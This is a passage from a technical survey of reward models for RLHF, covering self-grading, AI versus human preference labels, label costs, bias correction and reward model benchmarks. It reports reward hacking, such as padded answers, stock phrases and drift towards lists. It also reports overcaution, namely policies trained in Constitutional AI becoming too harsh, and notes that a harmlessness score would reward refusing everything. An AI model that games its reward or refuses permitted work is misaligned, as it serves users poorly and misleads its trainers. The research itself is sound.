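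GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model. The share of wins rose from 9.9% before the first round of self-grading to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Performance in mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expect the gains to level off in practice. They also used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions during training and decide when to stop.

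*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a simplified model. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. With $\beta=1$, the formula for the ideal policy squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

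The policy has become far more consistent without any new information. Accuracy rises from 60% to 96% if the favoured answer was right, and falls from 40% to 4% if it was wrong. A correct answer that the policy rarely gives almost disappears. Self-grading can therefore improve a model on tasks where it is usually right and make it worse on tasks where it is usually wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that existing methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer. Judging one step is a smaller task, but the model that made the mistakes still does the grading.

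### Majority answers and synthetic embeddings

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, used the number of similar answers in place of a grade. After an ordinary round of reinforcement learning, they sampled ten answers per instruction from the trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, its highest-scoring answer became the winner of a new pair, and a random answer from the other groups became the loser. They retrained the reward model on both the human and new pairs, then trained a fresh policy against it.

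People preferred this policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, against 55.1% for a policy trained in the ordinary way. With only 805 instructions, a difference of that size could be due to chance. A variant reached 56.5% without new preference labels, by training the reward model only to find what two of the policy's answers to the same instruction have in common. If the gains are real, more than half of the improvement may come from the reward model's familiarity with the policy's answers rather than from new preference labels.

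The majority can be wrong, and its members can also share a stylistic bias. Lang and colleagues give answers to a question about which drawers to have for clothes. The ordinary policy replied in a paragraph, while the policy trained on majority labels gave a long list that included drawers for cleaning supplies and first-aid items. One example proves little, but it resembles the drift towards lists that Eisenstein and colleagues measured.

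Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new pairs without generating text. A language model represents each prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They train a small network to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and then restore it. To make a new answer, they add a little random noise to the compressed version, restore it, and give the result the same label as the original. Four noisy copies plus the original give five versions of each answer, so one labelled pair becomes 25, all based on a single judgement.

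In each new pair, the winner provably keeps its lead over the loser, minus an amount that grows with the noise and the restoration error. In reported tests starting from 1,000 human pairs, this method produced better reward models than training on generated text did, and it generated data 18 times as fast. The new pairs can make a reward model less sensitive to the quirks of a small dataset. But the guarantee holds only while the noise is small, so the new pairs stay close to the labelled ones. If the judges compared only three-sentence answers, the new pairs can't reliably teach the reward model how those judges would rate a page with headings.

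### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when the developer does go back to the judge for new labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and a simulated judge labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, the smaller reward models 70 million, and the judge 7 billion. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

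They compared three decisions that a developer has to make in every round.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; mean or lowest score of all models so far; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference between the latest model, the mean and averaged parameters at 70 million parameters |
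| Starting point of the policy | Reference policy; latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | The reference policy was most robust |

Repeated rounds helped under most of these options. The first-round policy began to lose gold reward as it moved away from the reference policy, and its gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. Policies restarted from the reference policy in the fourth round stayed above zero at such distances. Most of the improvement came early, and gains shrank after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every option.

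With the labels from all rounds pooled, the reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Reusing old reward models instead worked much less well at the smaller model size. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, using either the mean or the lowest score across all the models came close to the results of pooling. The members of this ensemble had learned from different answers, unlike those in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

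Restarting from the reference policy discards the previous round's training but keeps the comparisons collected from it. If the first policy learned to write padded answers, the judge has now compared some of them, and those comparisons are used to train the next reward model. The new policy can benefit from them without starting with the habit of padding. A policy that continues from the previous round has to unlearn the habit first, and long optimisation has made its answers less varied, so it tries fewer alternatives.

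Policies that continued directly from one round to the next overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending gave steady improvement on average but couldn't recover the runs that had gone badly wrong. Restarting limits each policy to what one round of training can achieve. Wolf and colleagues expect blending to catch up with restarting over more rounds, particularly with larger reward models, which are less prone to overoptimisation to begin with.

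The rounds are not guaranteed to converge. An existing theorem on models that change the data they later have to predict guarantees convergence only if a small change in the reward model leads to a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can break this condition. A slightly different reward model may lead the policy to a completely different exploit, which the next reward model can correct only after the judge has seen it.

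### More labels or better-placed labels

Pooling all the labels changes both their number and the answers they cover. The runs that used only the latest labels help separate these effects. In the fourth round, their reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first, but the answers compared came from a trained policy instead of the reference policy. These runs also avoided the collapse beyond 200 nats. Collecting labels on a trained policy's answers was therefore enough to prevent the worst failure, without enlarging the training set.

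Pooling brought a further gain, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. The gain could come from having more labels or from covering the full range of policies from the reference to the latest. A run with 4,000 labels on the reference policy's answers would help distinguish these explanations, but Wolf and colleagues didn't include one.

Ensembles and best-and-worst pairs both produced gains without new labels. Ensembles cancelled errors that differ between models, while best-and-worst pairs trained the reward model on the policy's own answers. In these experiments, only new comparisons by the judge could correct an error that every reward model shares, such as giving high scores to lists when half of the policy's answers have turned into lists.

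## Human ratings: AI labels compared with human labels

In most of the experiments so far, the judge was a model. To find out whether AI labels can replace human ones, researchers have to train policies on each kind and ask people to compare the results. The first large attempt was *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels about harm.

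### Constitutional AI and the labels that stayed human

The constitution was a short list of principles. In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then critiqued and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and a pretrained model was fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model generated two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model used one of 16 principles to choose the less harmful answer, and the probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label.

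Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 pairs that the feedback model had labelled for harm and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, all supplied by people. For reinforcement learning they added 965,442 model-written prompts, so about three quarters of the prompts in that stage had no labelled answers. They had also used human feedback to train the helpful assistant that wrote the first drafts.

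Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they rated the policies trained on AI harm labels as less harmful than those trained on human labels. But the policies trained on human labels also started from a plain pretrained model, without the stage of rewritten answers. The crowdworkers' instructions differed too. Bai and colleagues told the workers in this comparison that, when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. The workers who had earlier supplied the human labels had no such instruction, and their choices probably rewarded evasiveness.

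The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI labels are flexible than that they are more accurate. A developer who wants fewer evasive answers can change a principle and have the model relabel every pair, but would have to replace human labels collected under the old instructions.

Long training against the reward model produced reward hacking. Some policies became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Overconfident labels also led to more extreme answers. A feedback model that writes out its reasoning usually commits to one option, which pushes its probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 between the two answers, compared with 0.4 for a 60% label. Bai and colleagues improved behaviour by limiting these labels to between 40% and 60%.

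### The same pairs with two sets of labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2024) made a more direct comparison. Google's PaLM 2 Large relabelled the pairs in existing human preference data for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, one reward model learned from the human labels and another from the AI labels, and each reward model trained its own policy. The policies and reward models all used the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. These models are now far out of date, but few later studies have compared the two kinds of label so directly.

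The labeller usually wrote an assessment of the two answers before choosing one. To guard against position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, the researchers had the labeller judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%.

People then ranked the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced each one. The supervised baseline in the table is the policy before reinforcement learning. Each figure shows how often people preferred the first policy named.

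| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Human labels against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| Labels from a same-size model against supervised baseline | 68% | 59% | not tested |
| Direct scoring against supervised baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% |
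| Direct scoring against labels from a same-size model | 60% | 56% | not tested |

Raters had no significant preference between the policies trained on AI and human labels. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters compared with 132. Lee and colleagues used the relation between length and raters' choices to estimate how raters would have judged summaries of equal length. This adjustment removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline but left the two policies about equal.

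For harmless dialogue, people judged each answer separately. They rated as harmless 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. This measure doesn't account for usefulness, so a policy that refused every request could score 100%. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after adjusting for length.

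Policies trained with AI labels were as good as those trained with human labels, even though the reward models trained on AI labels agreed less often with held-out human choices. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels matched those choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. The models trained on human labels had an advantage in this test because their training labels came from the same source as the held-out choices.

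PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on an estimated 73% to 77%. The comparison favors the model because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Even small differences in labelling could matter. When they trained one policy on labels with 76.1% agreement and another on labels with 78.0%, people preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time.

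### Labels and scores from a small model

In the main experiment, the labeller was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have improved simply by learning from a better model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary task with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but the resulting policy still beat the supervised baseline 68% of the time. This could happen if many of the labeller's errors were random and largely averaged out.

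Another experiment used direct scoring, which removes the separate reward model. During training, PaLM 2 Extra-Small gave a probability to every score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The reward was the average of these scores, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the model gives 40% to a 7, 40% to an 8 and 20% to a 9, the average before rescaling is 7.8.

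People preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the same-size labeller 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it doesn't use a reward model, which adds errors and has learned only from the initial policy's answers. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, as in the self-rewarding experiments. People preferred the trained policy to the initial one 66% of the time.

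Lambert describes how language models were first used as judges to label preferences, and later for evaluation and to assign rewards based on written criteria. These rewards can extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with human labellers. They based the AI estimate on GPT-4's 2023 price, although they used PaLM 2 for the labelling. Each pair took two passes, each with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The human estimate used a commercial service's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words per pair. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human labellers.

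The estimate leaves out the cost of training human labellers and setting up the AI judge. It also assumes a crowdworker is the right alternative. Lee and colleagues say that experts trained to follow strict policies should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, where an expert's label would presumably cost much more than $0.67.

### The stronger-critic objection

Although AI labels may cost little, the model that produces them might be more useful for writing answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, pointed out that many open models first learned from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage might come from the switch to a stronger model rather than from reinforcement learning.

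"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compared training methods on several open models, using a fixed set of prompts. In the usual setup, a model first trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, and GPT-4 then labelled pairs of answers to the remaining prompts for DPO. This generally beat training on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, often by more than 10 percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better and required no preference labels.

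In a control experiment, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 as both teacher and critic. They trained a model to imitate GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts and to learn from GPT-4's preferences on the remaining 90%. This model did little or no better than one trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They found the same pattern with Claude in both roles. They also note that a comparison can take more computing than an answer, because the critic has to read two answers before choosing.

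A simulation with 100 possible actions illustrates one explanation. The teacher's typical action ranked around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Reinforcement learning improved the student, but imitating the teacher improved it more because the student's own samples contained almost no actions as good as the teacher's. For example, suppose a student gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer scores 1 point higher than every other answer. Under the formula for the ideal policy with $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but the student still gives it only 2% of the time.

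Another experiment suggests that sampling isn't the whole explanation, since the choice of base model mattered far more than the source of the sampled answers. When Llama 7B learned from pairs built with the stronger Mistral 7B's answers, its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral reached 68.5% with pairs built from Llama's answers and 71.1% with pairs built from its own.

The objection weakens one of Lee and colleagues' results, the 71% win rate. They didn't train a baseline on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, and a model trained that way might have matched or exceeded that rate. The objection doesn't explain why AI and human labels produced equally good policies, since both policies started from the same baseline and learned from the same pairs. A stronger critic also doesn't explain the gain in helpful dialogue, where the critic was the initial policy itself. Sharma and colleagues'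 evidence also differs in that GPT-4 or Claude, rather than people, chose the winners in their tests.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) provides further evidence that useful feedback doesn't have to come from a stronger model. Labels from a weak model trained for the task were about as good as human labels or better, and in some cases a labeller with 125 million parameters gave better feedback than prompted GPT-4. GPT-4 did part of the evaluation, so these results don't show that people would agree.

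Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare detailed answers than to write them. Imitation also requires a teacher that writes better answers than the model being trained. A developer training the strongest available model has no such teacher, but can still use a model to compare sampled answers.

### A small human set that steers machine labels

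Combining human and AI labels didn't help in Lee and colleagues' test. On summaries, the policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not significant.

Routing gives people only the pairs that an AI judge is most likely to mislabel, though these are difficult to identify in advance. Suppose the judge mislabels 5% of 80,000 easy pairs and 40% of 20,000 hard ones, for 12,000 errors in all. People also mislabel 5% of the easy pairs but only 20% of the hard ones. Having people label 20,000 pairs chosen at random would prevent about 800 errors, while having them label all the hard pairs would prevent 4,000.

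In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to find a reward model's weak spots. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, more than 99% of which contained prompts or answers written by models. After selecting and relabelling, they had 26 million pairs, which they used to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked a small set, and the researchers tested the current reward model on it. They retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for each pair the model got wrong, four for each pair it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. This gave the next reward model the most new data where the previous one had been weakest. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked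 pairs as examples.

The second stage processed the remaining pairs without people. Liu and colleagues filtered the data with two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs, and used language models to relabel many of the disputed pairs.

In a test of one round, human checking helped most. Human curation raised the average benchmark score 2.3 points above the starting model's, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs raised the score 0.9 points above plain machine labelling.

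The annotators in this pipeline had a lot of help. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With machine-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for, the score reached 72.1. It reached 74.2 with the full procedure, which also let annotators use search engines and advanced language models. Liu and colleagues then measured how often different methods reproduced the labels from the full procedure.

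| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures favour methods that combine people and models, because people used models to produce the reference labels. Combining the two is still plausibly better for factual and coding questions, where an annotator may not know the answer but can check it with the right tools.

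Adding more preference pairs improved the reward model only after the pairs were curated. In an earlier version of the dataset, training on 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. With about 290,000 curated pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Reversing the labels on some discarded pairs improved the scores further, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, though Liu and colleagues didn't check them systematically.

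Human annotation took about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Liu and colleagues report that fully automatic curation didn't give satisfactory results, but they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale, and stronger AI judges may need less human help. Annotators were also asked to apply set criteria instead of their own taste, so the procedure may leave out minority preferences.

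### Correcting a biased judge

A small sample of human labels can also be used to correct AI labels statistically. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that measures the judge's bias on human-labeled pairs and subtracts it from the training loss.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs of the same kind, the judge prefers the longer answer 71% of the time, while people prefer it 58% of the time. Subtracting the judge's bias of 13 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 57% for the large set. Pooling all the labels would give 69.9%, because the human labels make up only about 1% of the total.

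Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to DPO. Write $\ell(\pi;z)$ for the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with human label $z$, and $\hat z$ for the AI judge's label. With $N$ pairs labelled only by the judge and $n$ pairs labelled by both, the corrected loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j)-\ell(\pi;z_j)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on AI labels. The second estimates how much that loss differs from the loss human labels would give. The bracket is zero where the judge and the person agree.

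The weight $w_j$ is needed when the two sets contain different kinds of answers. It is the probability of the pair's two answers under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled answers. If each answer is ten times as likely under the first model, the weight is 100. A few human labels with large weights can then dominate the correction. If people labelled no answers of a certain kind, such as page-long reports, weighting cannot be used to estimate the judge's bias on them.

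The correction also treats human labels as correct, so it can't remove a bias that people share with the judge. Its DPO version assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Xia and colleagues' second method avoids this assumption by directly estimating how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's. But its weights depend on the policy being trained, so they can become extreme as the policy moves away from the answers that people labelled.

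The AI labels help more when the judge agrees with people more often. In the example, the 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 3.1 points. The corrected estimate would have a margin of 3.0 points if the judge disagreed with people on 25% of pairs, and 2.3 points if it disagreed on 15%. Xia and colleagues report that their methods performed almost as well as training on human labels for the whole dataset in experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. When tasks have real outcomes, those outcomes can replace the human labels.

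### Preferences and votes

All these methods use paid raters' choices as the standard. People also express preferences when they vote on answers online. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared those votes with AI judgements in *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026). They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four levels.

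AI judges predicted these levels poorly. The average rank correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.18 for Claude, about zero for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. A simple predictor using scores for an answer's logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36.

When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write answers that would attract more votes, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, emotional appeal and memorable expression were more strongly associated with votes, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. If AI labels also favor explanation, a reward model trained on them could train a policy to explain too much.

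Reader votes are a poor standard for quality. They depend on how many people see an answer and when it appears, and ranking answers only against others to the same question removes only part of this effect. Readers may also vote for a joke or a moving story that doesn't help the person who asked. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a sign of engagement, not as a direct measure of preference.

People judged the answers differently when they compared them directly. The researchers showed 100 annotators pairs of answers, one written by a model and one taken from a platform, and asked which they would rather like or endorse and which looked more human. The annotators preferred the model's answer in 60.4% of comparisons, although they thought the platform answer looked more human in 93.3%. They answered both questions on the same screen, so judging which answer looked human may have influenced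 their preference.

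## Benchmarks: do a reward model's test scores predict training results?

Training a policy against every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers usually compare the candidates on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers with known right choices. Later benchmarks followed the format of *RewardBench* (2024), which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts the reward model as right if it scores the better one higher. By early 2025, the best reward models were right at least 95% of the time on RewardBench, which made them hard to tell apart.

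### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by giving most prompts one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct answer above all three. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one prompt 2.0 and the wrong answers 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. On another prompt, it gives the correct answer 1.4 and the wrong ones 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2. Counted as pairs, five of the six comparisons are right, or 83%. Under the stricter rule, the model is right on only one of the two prompts, or 50%. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, compared with 50% on pairs. The rule is also closer to how developers use reward models, since best-of-n and rejection sampling keep only the top answer.

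The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The last column shows the results of the paper's highest scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series that Liu and colleagues trained on curated pairs.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements, often deep in the text | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
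| Mathematics | 183 | A wrong result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Mishandling a potentially harmful request | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Not being one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

Ties has its own scoring rule. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should rate them about equally. If it gives red 3.0, green 1.5 and brown 1.2, the order is acceptable, but the gap between the two correct answers is five times the gap between green and brown. Training on those scores would push a policy more strongly toward always saying red than away from saying brown. The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

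About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so neither reward models nor policies should have trained on them. The answers come from 20 different models as well as people. This variety matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower here than on the original benchmark.

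### Good at predicting best-of-n, poor at predicting training

To see what these scores predict, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones were right so often that the choice of reward model hardly mattered.

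They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after training | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three from the same lineage, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
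| Two from the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three from another lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score reliably predicted poor training results, but above about 50, higher scores did not predict better policies. The nine reward models in the first row differed by 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differed by barely one, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The three reward models with the highest scores were the best at picking answers but hardly improved the policy. Among the 14 reward models that scored above 49, the correlation between benchmark score and trained policy performance works out to about −0.7.

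The mismatch occurred even between closely related models. The three reward models in the last row came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B SFT and differs only in its later training. Other benchmarks also failed to predict the training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them.

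All 17 runs started from the same policy, so the size of the penalty for a mismatch may not carry over to other policies. For each run, Malik and colleagues also reported only the saved version that did best on the tasks themselves, so the table omits any decline after the peak. A developer without such tasks could not have picked the same version. They recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from one's own policy and prompts, instead of downloading the model.

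### Accurate scores that barely differ

In policy-gradient training, a policy learns from differences between the scores of its own samples. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still lead to very slow training if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The paper measures how much the scores differ by their variance over the policy's samples.

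The four wine-stain answers each have a probability of 25%, and we assume that their scores from the original example are their true quality. One reward model ranks all four correctly but shrinks the differences between their scores to a fiftieth of their true size. Another keeps the full spread but swaps the scores of A and C.

| | True quality | Correct order, narrow spread | A and C swapped, wide spread |
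|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.745 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.775 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.755 | 0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.725 | −0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance | 0.81 | 0.0003 | 0.81 |

Suppose one update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + 0.1 × (its score − the average score). With the wide scores, B's probability rises from 25% to 28.1%, and average true quality rises from 0.75 to 0.825. With the narrow scores, B's probability rises to 25.06% and average true quality to 0.7516. The less accurate reward model, which gives the wide scores, therefore improves average true quality 46 times as much in one update.

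Multiplying the narrow scores by 50 would solve the problem here. It would not help with a reward model that uses most of its range to separate gibberish from sensible text, because scores for sensible answers would still be close together relative to that range. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount, proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, since two policies produce different answers and the same reward model may separate one set well and the other badly. This could explain the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' runs, though nobody measured the variance there. Best-of-n avoids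 this problem because it picks B whether B leads by 1.0 or by 0.02, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

The proofs that compare reward models assume exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. Razin and colleagues tested the conclusions by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as a simulated judge. They trained reward models, varying how many prompts had answer pairs written by the policy and taking the other pairs from an existing dataset. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by compressing the judge's scores.

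| Pairs written by the policy | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed judge | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy, it was −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The compressed judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training directly on the gold reward, but with longer training the learned models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

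These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow, which makes accuracy look worse than it usually would. Razin and colleagues note that the relation varies with the reward models compared, but each model's accuracy in the table does not. A fixed test made of the dataset's answers would rank the 0% model first among the three trained models and the 100% model last, the reverse of their order on the answers the policy writes.

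### Rewording, length and format

Altering a benchmark's items can simulate some distribution shift. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, including paraphrasing the text, introducing typing errors, adding extra spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in programs. In the original mathematics items, every correct answer had its result in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

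Some of the changes are designed to mislead the reward model, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of correct code, and several of these pushed accuracy below chance. The changes also altered the ranking of the seven reward models. The one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy. They paraphrased each training answer and added a loss term that penalises the squared difference between the two versions' scores.

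| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training: original, altered | With paraphrase penalty: original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original items in every part of the benchmark, so a developer choosing by the ordinary benchmark would have rejected it. It raised accuracy on altered items in every part except safety, including on items altered in ways unlike paraphrasing. When the two reward models were used to select answers or training data, a language-model judge preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons.

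A reward model's confidence in its choice can fall without the choice changing. If the gap between two answers' scores shrinks from 2 to 0.5, the better answer still scores higher, but its Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred falls from 88% to 62%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models for such losses on chat items. The loss was statistically significant in 22 models when the answers were translated into another language, in 20 when words were replaced with synonyms, and in 11 when the prompt contained typing errors. The top model on RewardBench 2 was among those affected by all three changes. Losses were much rarer on mathematics and code.

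To test whether this matters for training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with small losses and five with large ones. They trained two policies on each, one with ordinary prompts and answers and one with altered ones, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The policy from the altered setting did worse as the reward model's loss increased, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing only reward models with small or large losses tends to inflate a correlation. The training also used the same kinds of alteration as the test, so the result shows that a test can predict worse training results from shifts its designers anticipated.

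### New domains and languages

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source as its training labels doesn't measure how well it handles a new subject. A good score may reflect patterns specific to that dataset, such as the length of its preferred answers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates the two kinds of test by training a reward model on one domain and testing it on others from which it has seen no examples.

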